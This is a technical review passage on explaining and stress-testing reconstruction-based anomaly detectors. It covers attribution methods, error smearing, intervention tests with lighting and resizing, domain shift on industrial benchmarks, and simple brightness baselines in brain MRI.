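The set-up for LIME makes its result easy to calculate by hand. Let $x$ be the image, $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction and $N$ the number of pixel values. When LIME switches a region off, it replaces the pixels there with those of the reconstruction. It then measures the mean squared error between the original image and this patched version. Pixels in the regions that stay on are identical in both and add nothing. With $m_i = 1$ if region $i$ is off and 0 if it is on, the error is

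$$f(m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i E_i, \qquad E_i = \sum_{p \in \text{region } i}(x_p - \hat{x}_p)^2.$$

This formula is already linear, so LIME's fit can only recover $E_i/N$, apart from the sign, where $E_i$ is the sum of the squared residuals in region $i$. The region's Shapley value is also $E_i/N$, because the region adds this amount no matter which others are off. Summing the residual map over each region would give the same numbers without the 5,000 altered images, which the autoencoder never processes anyway.

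*ShapBPT* (2026), a later paper from the same group, repeats the hazelnut experiment and notes that the function it explains is a mean squared error on the residual map, not a neural network. Its method divides the image along visible outlines and fits the masks much better than LIME does. This improves how the regions are drawn but reveals nothing more about how the detector works.

Relevance propagation gives a similar result for the autoencoder. Kauffmann and colleagues treat the reconstruction as a constant, so the relevance of pixel $p$ is its squared error, $(x_p - \hat{x}_p)^2$. The 25.9 for bottles therefore comes from comparing the squared residual map with the masks.

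In their conference slides, Rashid and colleagues present attribution as a way to separate the anomaly from reconstruction noise, but $E_i$ adds both kinds of error together. Summing over a region can smooth out stray pixels, but it can't distinguish a badly reconstructed thread from a damaged one. Comparing the residual map with the mask would be enough to expose a misplaced error, without attribution.

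LIME also explains the mean squared error, while the alarm depends on the maximum of the residual map. Suppose each pixel has a residual of 0.05 in a background region of 1,000 pixels, and 0.30 in a 25-pixel region that exactly covers a scratch. The background then contributes 2.5 to the sum of squared residuals, and the scratch contributes 2.25. LIME gives every pixel the value of its region, so the heat map is brightest in the background, although the maximum residual is on the scratch.

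Colour adds a smaller mismatch. Rashid and colleagues compute the score by reducing each pixel to the highest of its three colour values before subtracting. If a pixel with red 0.8 and green 0.2 is reconstructed with red 0.8 and green 0.6, the change in green doesn't affect the score, but it would increase a squared error over all three colours.

The four screws are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the detector flagged images for the wrong reasons. A more direct check for this detector would be to delete the masked area from the residual map and see whether the highest remaining value still exceeds the threshold. If it does, the error outside the defect was enough to trigger the alarm.

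### Error far from its cause

Even that check can't show what caused the error outside the mask, because a change in one place can alter the reconstruction elsewhere. Consider another linear autoencoder for images of two pixels. All normal images are multiples of (0.6, 0.8), and the network reproduces them exactly. Suppose a defect brightens the right pixel of (0.6, 0.8) from 0.8 to 1.05. The network computes the code $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 1.05 = 1.2$ and outputs (0.72, 0.96). The left pixel is off by 0.12 and the right one by 0.09, so 64% of the squared error falls on the pixel that the defect didn't change.

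Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, tested how often this happens with real data, using principal component analysis to reconstruct car specifications such as weight, engine size and price. In each of 957 trials, Takeishi replaced one of a car's 11 values with the highest value in the test set. The altered feature had the largest reconstruction error in only 31.6% of the trials. In one trial, the weight was altered but engine size had the largest error.

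Takeishi's alternative computes Shapley values from the expected error when only some features are known and the others follow their distribution given the known ones. This ranked the altered feature first in 48.4% of the trials. When the replacement was the lowest value, the raw error ranked the altered feature first in 27.1% of the trials, and the Shapley values did so in 48.4% again. The exact calculation relies on the Gaussian model behind principal component analysis, so it can't be applied directly to a deep autoencoder.

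Engineers who monitor machines call this problem smearing. *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019) gives an example with eight sensors in which a healthy sensor has the largest contribution until the fault in another exceeds 15%. In images, smearing is a second possible explanation for the hazelnut with the cut shell. The network may always reconstruct the top of the nut badly, or the cut may have changed the code and with it the reconstruction of the top, and the squared residual is the same in both cases.

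### Following the cause through the encoder

The gradient of the error with respect to the input measures how the error responds to each pixel, including the pixel's effect on the code and thus on the entire reconstruction. For a linear autoencoder of the kind above, this gradient equals $2(x - \hat{x})$, which is twice the residual, so it doesn't improve on the residual as an explanation.

Integrated gradients, another common method, add up the gradient along a straight path from a reference image to the actual one and multiply the result by the change in each pixel. In the two-pixel example, everything depends on the reference:

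| Attribution | Left pixel (intact) | Right pixel (brightened) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared residual | 0.0144 | 0.0081 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients from the reconstruction | 0.0144 | 0.0081 |
| Integrated gradients from the intact image | 0 | 0.0225 |

The method assigns all the error to the right pixel if it starts from the image as it was before the defect. A factory doesn't have that image, and starting from the reconstruction instead only gives the squared residual. *ABIGX* (2023), a framework for explaining faults in industrial processes, describes a similar equivalence between integrated gradients and the older contribution plots for principal component analysis.

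Tritscher and colleagues show that a good reference is hard to find. Replacing the bent part of a wire mesh with the average of the training images creates a grey patch, which is itself an anomaly. They also searched for a nearby image with a low anomaly score. With this reference, the pixel-level AUROC of integrated gradients on grid rose from 64.1 to 96.2. But the reference image looked the same as the defective one, with the wires still bent, because the search had found tiny changes that lower the detector's score. An attribution can locate a defect very well without showing which visible features the detector responds to.

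In a separate test on an autoencoder for accounting records, they let relevance flow through both the input and the reconstruction, which raised the attribution's AUROC from 65.3 to 88.0. They describe the original rule as holding the input constant, whereas Kauffmann and colleagues say they held the reconstruction constant. The gain shows that both paths matter, but it doesn't measure how wrong the bottle maps were.

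An earlier paper, *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019), selects the outputs with the largest errors and uses SHAP to find the inputs that influenced them. More recent methods, mostly for sensor data, change the input and run the model again. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) uses ARCANA, which tries to correct as few sensor readings as possible so that the autoencoder reconstructs the corrected input well. This can overcome smearing if enough other readings are intact. In the two-pixel example, changing either pixel alone makes the image normal, so either could be the defective one. But if a third pixel also matches the original brightness, only changing the defective pixel makes all three agree.

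*Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) also adjusts the input until the error is low, but first uses the reconstruction errors to choose which features it may change. If smearing has put the error on the wrong feature, that choice can exclude the real cause.

Other methods replace one sensor's readings at a time. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) sets a sensor's past readings to their training median and recomputes a forecasting model's score. It warns that the result describes the model's response and may not match the effect of a physical intervention. A median reading can also be implausible next to the other readings, like the grey patch in the wire mesh. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) therefore uses replacements that are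 plausible given the other sensors, which it approximates with similar normal examples.

Raw residuals are still used as explanations. *Explainable Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection in IEC 61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026), a paper on monitoring communications in electrical substations, presents each feature's squared error as that feature's contribution to the alarm.

### Testing the explanations themselves

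In *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026) compared the residual map with five methods that send gradients through the network. They converted sound recordings of an industrial wood planer into images of frequency over time, and trained an ordinary autoencoder and a masked one, which learns to fill in hidden patches. Experts marked the audible faults in 46 recordings.

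The residual map located faults best for the ordinary autoencoder, with an F-score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.55. A simple gradient map did best for the masked autoencoder, at 0.63. The masked autoencoder's residual map was the most reliable choice across both of the study's measures, and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the encoder, was the worst. The sample excludes recordings with unclear faults, and 34 of its 46 recordings contain the same kind of fault, an uneven or thick board.

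Their second measure was faithfulness. Elrashid and colleagues replaced the highlighted parts of the input with the reconstruction, ran the network again on the patched input, and calculated

$$FF = \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{error after patching}}{\text{error before patching}},\ 0\right).$$

Unlike the LIME set-up, this tests how the network responds, but it can still rate the place where the error appears above the place where the defect is. In the two-pixel example, the error before patching is 0.0225. Replacing the intact left pixel with its reconstruction, 0.72, lowers the error to 0.0029, which gives the left pixel a faithfulness of 0.87. Replacing the brightened right pixel with its reconstruction, 0.96, lowers the error only to 0.0092, which gives a faithfulness of 0.59. Restoring the right pixel's original value of 0.80 would have removed the error completely, but the patch doesn't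 do this because the defect also affects the reconstruction.

The faithfulness of explanations is similarly hard to test in classifiers. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, notes that test results depend on the size of the altered image regions and on what replaces them.

Another way to check an explanation is to remove everything it covers and see how well the detector still works. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) provides such a check for PatchCore, a detector that compares image features with stored normal ones. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder to split the features into interpretable components and a remainder they don't capture. Across 40 categories, the AUROC was 0.872 for the original detector, 0.837 with the interpretable components alone, and 0.870 with the remainder alone. An explanation built only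 from the interpretable components would therefore omit information that is enough by itself to nearly match the original detector's performance.

An attribution is therefore better for suggesting which feature might drive the score than for proving that it does. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) first used heat maps, which highlighted background pixels in another type of detector, then changed how the images were resized and measured the effect on detection.

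## Changing the image on purpose to see what moves the score

An attribution divides up the score an image received, but it can't show what the score would have been with a dimmer lamp or without the scratch. To find that out, a tester can change only the lamp and score the part again. Any difference between the two scores comes from the lamp. Smearing isn't a problem here, because the tester knows what changed and doesn't have to infer it from where the error appears.

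An ordinary test set doesn't allow this comparison, because its defective and intact images show different parts, perhaps in different light.

### A two-by-two test

To compare a nuisance feature with an anomaly, the tester needs four images of the same part: intact and scratched, each under the regular lamp and a different one. Let $S_{an}$ be the anomaly score, with $a = 1$ if the part is scratched and $n = 1$ if the lighting has changed. The average effect of the scratch is

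$$E_{\text{anomaly}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_{10} - S_{00}) + (S_{11} - S_{01})\big],$$

and the average effect of the lighting is

$$E_{\text{nuisance}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_{01} - S_{00}) + (S_{11} - S_{10})\big].$$

The interaction, $I = (S_{11} - S_{01}) - (S_{10} - S_{00})$, measures how much the new lighting strengthens or weakens the effect of the scratch.

Take the earlier invented image of 128 × 128 pixels, with a scratch of 100 pixels that leaves a residual of 0.30 and an ordinary error of 0.05 everywhere else. Suppose the new lamp raises the ordinary error to 0.07 and leaves the residual on the scratch unchanged. The summed squared errors are:

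| | Regular lighting | Changed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 41.0 | 80.3 |
| Scratched | 49.7 | 88.8 |

The scratch adds 8.7 to the score under the regular lamp and 8.5 under the new one, or 8.6 on average. The new lamp adds 39.3 for the intact part and 39.1 for the scratched one, or 39.2 on average. A harmless change in lighting therefore moves the score more than four times as much as the defect does. The interaction is only −0.2, so the scratch raises the score by about the same amount under either lamp.

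One part isn't enough for a conclusion, so the tester would repeat the comparison on many parts and measure both effects against the usual spread of scores among intact parts. A scratch that adds 8.6 to the score is easy to detect if the scores of intact parts differ by 1 or 2, but very hard to detect if they differ by 20.

The cleanest way to get the four images is to photograph a part under both lamps, scratch it, and photograph it under both again. Digital editing is easier, and Meissen and colleagues used it to draw circles into healthy brain slices. But an edit can introduce a new anomaly, like the grey patch that replaced the bent wires in Tritscher and colleagues' mesh. The tester must also decide which changes should not affect the score. The brain scan detector in *IterMask3D* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is meant to find imaging artefacts as well as lesions, so it is correct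 to give a scan with an artefact a higher score.

### When a new threshold is enough

In the example, a threshold of 45 separates the intact part from the scratched one under the regular lamp. After the lamp changes, the same threshold flags both, but a threshold of 84.5 separates them again. The AUROC is 1 under either lamp because it depends only on the order of the scores, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change that order. Applying any other increasing function to all the scores doesn't change it either.

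If both lamps are in use, a single threshold no longer works, because the intact part under the new lamp scores 80.3 and the scratched part under the old one only 49.7. The AUROC over all four images is 0.75. A separate threshold for each lamp would solve this if the factory records which lamp lit each picture. Scanners can cause similar trouble in brain MRI. *The OOD Blind Spot of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Heer, Postels et al., 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.84 when reconstruction error was used to tell lesion-free slices of another dataset from slices like those used in training.

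The lamp can also act as a shortcut in the same four scores. If the test set contains only scratched parts under the new lamp and intact parts under the old one, the AUROC is 1, and the lamp accounts for 39 of the 48 points separating the two groups. Swapping the lamps reduces the AUROC to 0.

Changing the threshold cannot fix a change in ranking among images taken under the same lamp. The ranking can change when the new lamp affects some parts more than others. If it adds 50 points to the score of a glossy intact part, that part scores 91.0 and outranks the scratched part at 88.8. The ranking can also change when glare hides the scratch, which produces a large negative interaction.

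A tester with labelled defects can tell the two problems apart using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of industrial detectors, also reports F1-Max, the highest F1 that any threshold could reach. If F1 at the old threshold falls after a change but F1-Max stays the same, a new threshold is enough. If both fall, the detector has become worse at telling defective parts from intact ones.

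Even the best threshold can reject many good parts. Another of their measures is the share of good parts that a detector passes when its threshold lets through 2% of the bad ones. On VisA, a dataset of 12 kinds of object, the feature-reconstruction detector Reverse Distillation had an image-level AUROC of 95.0% but passed only 67.4% of the good parts at that threshold.

### Smoother images, more missed defects

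The resizing experiment in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* is one such intervention. Kauffmann and five co-authors released the paper as a preprint in 2024, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the journal version in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

Detectors usually work on shrunken copies of the MVTec AD photographs, here 224 × 224 pixels. The quick shrinking method keeps one pixel from each neighbourhood and discards the rest, which turns fine texture into speckle. Antialiasing smooths the transitions between pixels, which makes the image cleaner. The team trained its detectors on images shrunk with the quick method, then tested them on images shrunk with and without antialiasing.

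Their main detector, D2Neighbors, doesn't use a neural network. It scores an image $x$ by combining its squared pixel distances $\|x - u_j\|^2$ to the training images $u_j$, giving the nearest ones the most weight. The team also tried absolute differences and fourth powers instead of squares, and ran PatchCore, which takes its features from a pretrained network. They kept the five categories on which D2Neighbors did well: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. The table gives average F1 scores.

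| Detector | Quick resizing | Antialiased | Quick resizing, with blur layer | Antialiased, with blur layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, squared | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, absolute | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth power | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

With squared distances, the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%, even though image quality had improved. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the work, states more generally that less noise can make a detector miss anomalies, just as more noise can make it malfunction.

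The team had reason to expect this from a frequency analysis. They used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns $v_k$, from coarse to fine. These patterns are perpendicular to each other and have length one, so the squared distance splits exactly into one term per pattern:

$$\|x - u_j\|^2 = \sum_k \big(v_k^{T}(x - u_j)\big)^2.$$

Relevance propagation then showed how much each frequency contributed to the score. The real defects appeared mostly at middle frequencies. Fine patterns in harmless features also added a large amount to the score. These features included the bottle's border, the print on the capsule, the specks on the pill, the wood grain and the toothbrush bristles. Antialiasing removes much of this fine detail, so it should lower the scores from a detector that relies on it.

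Antialiasing the test image could lower every score substantially. If the test image and the training image each contain independent speckle with variance $v$, the speckle adds about $2v$ per pixel to their squared distance. Antialiasing removes the speckle from the test image only, which leaves about $v$. Suppose the speckle adds 40 to every score, a defect adds 9, and the threshold is 45. Antialiasing then lowers the score of a defective image from 49 to 29 and that of an intact image from 40 to 20. The detector now misses every defect, although a threshold of 25 would catch them all.

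A new threshold may recover some of the real loss, since the team attributes the missed defects to lower scores on every image. The F1 scores don't show how much, because they depend on the threshold as well as the ranking. PatchCore's drop in F1 on toothbrushes, from 0.89 to 0.64, looks more serious. The defects there are thin bent bristles, and the team suggests that antialiasing made them too faint for the pretrained network to detect. If so, changing the threshold wouldn't help.

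The power to which pixel differences are raised matters because speckle is weak but covers the whole image. Suppose speckle changes 10,000 pixels by 0.05 each and a defect changes 100 pixels by 0.5 each. The absolute differences add up to 500 for the speckle and 50 for the defect. The squared differences add up to 25 for each, and the fourth powers add up to about 0.06 for the speckle and 6.25 for the defect. In the experiment, antialiasing worsened the results most with absolute differences and least with fourth powers.

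The team placed the blur layer, a Gaussian blur of 11 × 11 pixels, in front of each detector before training. Training and test images both pass through it, which removes most of the detail that depends on the resizing method. With the blur, F1 on the antialiased images was 0.93 for squared distances and 0.96 for PatchCore. Both detectors also did better on the original images, which is good evidence that they didn't need the finest detail in these five categories. But the selection of categories favours D2Neighbors, and the same blur might erase defects such as hairline cracks in other products.

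### What carries over to autoencoders

Neither D2Neighbors nor PatchCore is an autoencoder, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about reconstruction-based detectors.

The D2Neighbors score, a squared distance between the image and a template, is the closest parallel to reconstruction error. A common autoencoder score, $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, uses the reconstruction as the template, and the split into frequencies is exact for this score. An autoencoder that loses fine detail leaves most of the image's speckle in the residual map, so cleaning the image should lower the score. The proportional drop may be larger than in D2Neighbors because a blurred reconstruction has little speckle of its own. The speckle term would fall from about $v$ to almost zero, whereas in D2Neighbors it falls from $2v$ to $v$. Yamaç and colleagues' variational autoencoder behaved this way on blurred photographs.

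The rise from 4% to 26% in missed defects can't be used to predict how many defects an autoencoder would miss, because an autoencoder computes its template from the test image, whereas a stored training image stays the same. A cleaner input changes the autoencoder's latent code and therefore the whole reconstruction. If the network copies speckle well, the residual is small with either resizing method. PatchCore is even less comparable, because its score is a maximum over distances between features of a pretrained network.

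### New backgrounds and viewpoints

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift*, tested reconstruction-based detectors on photographs of aircraft engine blades. The training images show 521 normal blades against black, grey or blue backgrounds. One test group matches these conditions, and three others have new backgrounds, new lighting or new camera positions.

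They compared two detectors that hide parts of the image and fill in the missing pixels (RIAD and InTra) with two that reconstruct features from a pretrained network (Reverse Distillation and their own MMR). The table gives PRO scores in per cent. PRO measures how well a detector marks each defective region, giving small and large regions equal weight.

| Detector | Unchanged | New background | New lighting | New viewpoint |
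|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIAD | 71.9 | 33.4 | 65.3 | 62.2 |
| InTra | 76.8 | 74.8 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| Reverse Distillation | 86.4 | 86.4 | 86.7 | 82.9 |
| MMR | 89.6 | 90.1 | 90.2 | 86.3 |

RIAD's score on new backgrounds fell by more than half, while InTra, which also reconstructs pixels, lost only 2 points, so pixel reconstruction alone doesn't explain RIAD's drop. RIAD was already a poor detector in the unchanged group, where its image-level AUROC was 38.6%, meaning it usually ranked defective blades as more normal than intact ones. Zhang and colleagues ran it from unofficial code, which may partly explain the poor result.

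The groups contain different photographs, so this is not a two-by-two test, and some groups may be easier than others. MMR's image-level AUROC was 88.8% under new lighting and 85.6% in the unchanged group, but the unfamiliar light is unlikely to have helped.

Zhang and colleagues also observed that all the detectors they first examined gave higher scores to normal regions in the changed conditions. Reverse Distillation's image-level AUROC fell from 82.4% to 71.9% when defective and intact blades were both shown from new viewpoints. A uniform rise in scores would not have lowered the AUROC, so a higher threshold alone couldn't restore its performance. In a second dataset, made up of videos, RIAD had an AUROC of 78.0% on a video with a view similar to one in training, and 47.1% and 43.2% on two others. PatchCore, however, rose from 71.1% on the first of these videos to 86.0% on the second,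 another sign that the videos differ in difficulty as well as viewpoint.

In *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (June 2026), Diaz-Bone, Caraballo and colleagues changed only the background, cutting out the objects in ten MVTec AD categories, with any defects intact, and pasting them onto random textures. The scores of the three feature-reconstruction detectors, FRE, Reverse Distillation and MMR, each fell from about 97% to about 81%. PatchCore fell from 98.2% to 89.1%, and U-Flow, which models the probability of features, fell only from 98.1% to 96.3%. All five had scored within a point or so of each other on the original backgrounds, so this large difference did not show up on the standard benchmark.

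The size of the drop depended on the product. Reverse Distillation fell from 98.8% to 69.0% on capsules and from 97.2% to 63.1% on pills, but only from 98.7% to 91.0% on hazelnuts. The paper doesn't name the measure, though the values fit pixel-level AUROC. If so, background pixels now score higher than many defective ones, and no threshold on the residual map can separate the two.

It is also unclear whether the training images got new backgrounds. If they did, the detectors' failure is more serious, because they failed on variation that was included in training rather than on something new.

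### New lighting on the same scenes

MVTec AD 2, the successor to MVTec AD, allows a cleaner test of lighting. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced it, with more than 8,000 images of eight kinds of product, because the best detectors scored almost the same on the older benchmarks. According to MVTec, one hidden test set shows scenes under regular lighting and another the same scenes under varied lighting. *SuperAD* (2025) lists the conditions as regular, underexposed, overexposed and with additional light sources.

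*Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, November 2026) reports results for INP-Former, a detector that reconstructs pretrained features. For each test image, INP-Former extracts a few prototypes that summarise the image's normal content and rebuilds the features from them. The paper lists its results beside the dataset team's results for PatchCore and EfficientAD. EfficientAD combines an autoencoder with a student network that imitates a pretrained one. The measure is AU-PRO, the area under the PRO curve, calculated here up to the point where the detector wrongly marks 5% of normal pixels.

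| Detector | Regular lighting | Varied lighting |
|---|---|---|
| INP-Former, one prototype | 37.1% | 34.0% |
| INP-Former, six prototypes | 34.5% | 28.5% |
| EfficientAD, 256 × 256 pixels | 30.8% | 19.2% |
| PatchCore, 256 × 256 pixels | 28.8% | 26.0% |

With one prototype, INP-Former lost much less than EfficientAD under a new lamp. It may have adapted to the lamp, since it takes its prototypes from the test image. But PatchCore also lost much less than EfficientAD, and it compares every image with the same stored features. The detectors differ in input size and training settings, so the drop within each row is more informative than the gaps between rows.

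These drops combine the two kinds of failure. AU-PRO applies each threshold to all the images at once, so it falls if one lamp raises all scores and also if a lamp makes defects harder to find. Liang and Osorio Rivera separated the two on the public test images by computing AU-PRO within each lighting condition, where a separate threshold for each lamp would not undo any remaining drop. With six prototypes, AU-PRO was 32.8% under regular lighting, 33.3% for overexposed images, 28.1% for underexposed ones and 23.5% under the first of the additional lighting set-ups. With one prototype, it was 34.4%, 34.2%, 31.4% and 30.2%, respectively.

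The image-level results are harder to interpret because each category has only 4 to 12 normal images per condition. If one of four normal images moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top, the AUROC for that category would drop by 25 points and the average over eight categories by about 3. Most of the measured changes are no larger than that. With six prototypes, the average fell from 68.2% under regular lighting to 64.2% when underexposed and 66.5% under the first additional set-up. Liang and Osorio Rivera also trained each model only once.

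Still, their figures hint at a shift in scores between lamps that could be corrected. The six-prototype model's average AUROC was between 64.2% and 69.3% in the four conditions that cover all eight categories, but only 63.4% over all the images together. Pooling the images compares intact parts under one lamp with defective parts under another, as in the four-image example where the AUROC fell from 1 to 0.75. A separate threshold for each lamp might therefore recover a few points, but the model would remain far below the 99.7% it reached on MVTec AD, since it scored only 68.2% under regular lighting alone.

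## Simple baselines and confounded test sets in brain imaging

Nobody can scan the same patient with and without a tumour on two scanners, so the two-by-two test is rarely possible with real disease. An easier check tests the benchmark instead of the detector. The tester writes a rule that uses no information about normal anatomy, such as "the brighter the voxel, the more anomalous" (a voxel is the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel), and runs it on the same scans. If the rule does as well as the detector, a good result on that benchmark doesn't show that the detector learned what a normal brain looks like. Serrà and colleagues ran a check of this kind when they ranked photographs by PNG file size, and the ranking almost matched Glow's likelihood.

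Matching a brightness rule's score doesn't show how a detector works, though. Suppose the detector and the rule each find 80 of 100 lesions. If they find the same 80, brightness is a plausible explanation for the detector's success. But they may have only 60 in common, and then the detector finds 20 lesions that the rule misses.

### Why lesions look bright on FLAIR scans

Tissue brightness in an MRI scan depends on the scanner's settings. In T2-weighted scans, tissue with a lot of loosely bound water looks bright. Many lesions contain extra water because of swelling or inflammation, so they look bright. But the cerebrospinal fluid in and around the brain is usually even brighter.

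FLAIR (fluid-attenuated inversion recovery) suppresses the fluid. The scanner turns the magnetisation in the head upside down and waits while it recovers:

$$M(t) = M_0\left(1 - 2e^{-t/T_1}\right).$$

Here $M_0$ is the magnetisation before the pulse and $T_1$ is a recovery time that differs between materials. The magnetisation passes through zero at $t = T_1 \ln 2$, which is about 2.8 seconds for cerebrospinal fluid, with its $T_1$ of about 4 seconds. Brain tissue with a $T_1$ of about 1 second has regained 87% of its magnetisation by then, so a scan taken at that moment shows the tissue but almost no fluid. (Real scanners measure somewhat earlier, because the fluid doesn't recover fully between pulses.) Swollen or inflamed tissue stays bright, and nothing else in the image is as bright.

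The learned detector in *ASC-Net* (2021) marked cerebrospinal fluid and eyeballs as well as tumours on T2 scans of tumour patients. To remove these false positives, the team multiplied the detector's output by the FLAIR image, where the fluid and eyeballs look dark, and applied a brightness threshold.

### Brightness against learned detectors

Meissen, Kaissis and Rueckert tested a simple rule, thresholding FLAIR scans, in *Challenging Current Semi-Supervised Anomaly Segmentation Methods for Brain MRI* (2021). According to Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee, the rule gave better Dice scores and precision-recall curves than several learned detectors for both tumours and multiple sclerosis. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection using Aggregated Normative Diffusion* (2023) uses the rule as a baseline and says it works because both kinds of lesion are brighter than the tissue around them.

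A new detector can also look better than a simple method because the simple method was poorly implemented. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared thirty methods on seven medical datasets in *MedIAnomaly* and found that some papers had underestimated their baselines. An earlier paper had reported an AUROC of 83.0% for an ordinary autoencoder on a set of retinal scans. The autoencoder in *MedIAnomaly* reached 96.4%, higher than four of the six more elaborate methods listed beside it.

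*MIRTO*, a more recent study, is more favourable to learned detectors than the 2021 comparison. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee ran four of them on T2 scans of 312 tumour patients from BraTS 2020. Three of the detectors use residuals: REFLECT, which corrects a compressed version of the image in one step, and UCCD and cDDPM, two diffusion models guided by an encoding of the input. The fourth, AnomalyDINO, compares image features with those of healthy scans. As baselines, the study used the brightness of the T2 scan and of the FLAIR scan, standardised within each patient's brain:

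$$s = \frac{I - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $I$ is the voxel's intensity and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over that brain.

Dice depends on the threshold, so a comparison can favour a method just because its threshold was better chosen. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee therefore also compared the methods at thresholds where each wrongly marked the same average volume of healthy tissue, between 5 and 40 cm³. In this comparison, the three residual models beat T2 brightness by 0.28 to 0.46 Dice, and AnomalyDINO beat it by 0.10 at 20 cm³.

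FLAIR brightness was a much stronger baseline. In the table, the Dice scores use thresholds chosen on 24 other patients, with a target of at most 20 cm³ of false positives. The other columns need no threshold. "Per patient" means the average of the patients' separate results, and "pooled" means one calculation over all patients' voxels. The baselines' values in these columns are the detectors' results plus the reported differences.

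| Method | Dice | Average precision, per patient | Voxel AUROC, per patient | Voxel AUROC, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2 brightness | 0.085 | 0.258 | 0.836 | 0.815 |
| FLAIR brightness | 0.324 | 0.716 | 0.950 | 0.874 |
| REFLECT | 0.497 | 0.611 | 0.932 | 0.945 |
| UCCD | 0.539 | 0.608 | 0.865 | 0.862 |
| cDDPM | 0.519 | 0.630 | 0.873 | 0.867 |
| AnomalyDINO | 0.166 | 0.311 | 0.832 | 0.826 |

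FLAIR brightness beat all three residual models on both per-patient measures, but had a much lower Dice than any of them.

### Scan type, metric and model generation

The type of scan explains part of the disagreement with the 2021 comparison. The same rule on the same patients had a Dice of 0.324 on FLAIR and 0.085 on T2, probably because of cerebrospinal fluid. The ventricles and the grooves on the brain's surface hold more than 20 cm³ of this fluid, so a T2 threshold can reach its false-positive limit on fluid alone before it detects most of the tumour.

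The performance of learned detectors also depends on the type of scan. In the December 2025 benchmark by Frotscher and colleagues, seven of eight detectors had a higher Dice score on T2 scans of tumour patients than on T1-weighted scans, where tumours tend to look dark or faint. Disyre, which did best on T2, had a Dice score of 0.645 there and 0.264 on T1.

The choice of metric matters because standardised brightness isn't comparable between patients. Suppose a tumour is brighter than healthy tissue by three times the healthy tissue's standard deviation and fills a share $f$ of the brain. The tumour raises both the mean and the standard deviation, so its own standardised brightness is

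$$\frac{3(1-f)}{\sqrt{1 + 9f(1-f)}}.$$

The tumours in the study ranged from 7 to 362 cm³, or roughly 0.5% to 25% of a brain of 1,400 cm³. A tumour's standardised brightness falls from 2.9 at 0.5% to 1.4 at 25%, although the tissue looks exactly the same. In the patient with the small tumour, healthy tissue two standard deviations above the healthy average gets 1.9, so it ranks above the other patient's tumour. This lowers the pooled AUROC, which ranks all patients together, but not the average of per-patient AUROCs. It also lowers Dice when the same threshold is used for every patient. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee suggest this kind of explanation for FLAIR's lower pooled results, though they didn't test it separately.

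They also repeated their comparisons with 15,552 combinations of reasonable evaluation choices, such as the metric, the threshold rule and the averaging method. FLAIR brightness beat each residual model in 25% to 33% of these combinations, while T2 brightness almost never did.

*MIRTO* can't show how much of the improvement over the 2021 results comes from better models, because it included no older detectors and none that received FLAIR scans. Its three residual models come from recent papers, whereas the 2021 comparison took place before diffusion-based detectors became common in brain imaging. But AnomalyDINO, also a recent method, was indistinguishable from T2 brightness in per-patient AUROC.

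### What matching or beating a baseline can prove

FLAIR brightness is a relevant feature when the task is to find tumours, because it reflects water that the disease has brought into the tissue. Radiologists look for it too, so a detector that relies on it may be using a valid sign of disease. In this case, the baseline test shows whether the detector adds anything to a simple threshold. For a tool that only outlines bright tumours on FLAIR, the threshold may be enough.

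A detector meant to find any abnormality needs more than a rule that flags bright tissue. An old stroke can leave a fluid-filled cavity, which looks dark on FLAIR, and a shrunken brain region may not change in brightness at all. The rule also relies on prior knowledge about lesions, namely that bright rather than dark tissue is suspicious. For this reason, *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection using Aggregated Normative Diffusion* treats it as a semi-supervised baseline, in contrast to its own fully unsupervised method.

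The baseline must also use the same scans as the detector. The detectors in *MIRTO* never received the FLAIR scans, so scoring below FLAIR brightness on some measures doesn't mean that they learned nothing about anatomy. The study treats FLAIR only as a reference. T2 brightness is a fair comparison, and the wide margin in Dice shows that it alone can't explain the residual models' results.

This comparison doesn't rule out a stronger simple baseline. The T2 baseline treats each voxel separately, while REFLECT smooths its residuals over neighbouring pixels. A rule that smoothed the T2 scan and excluded the fluid might come much closer to the detectors' performance.

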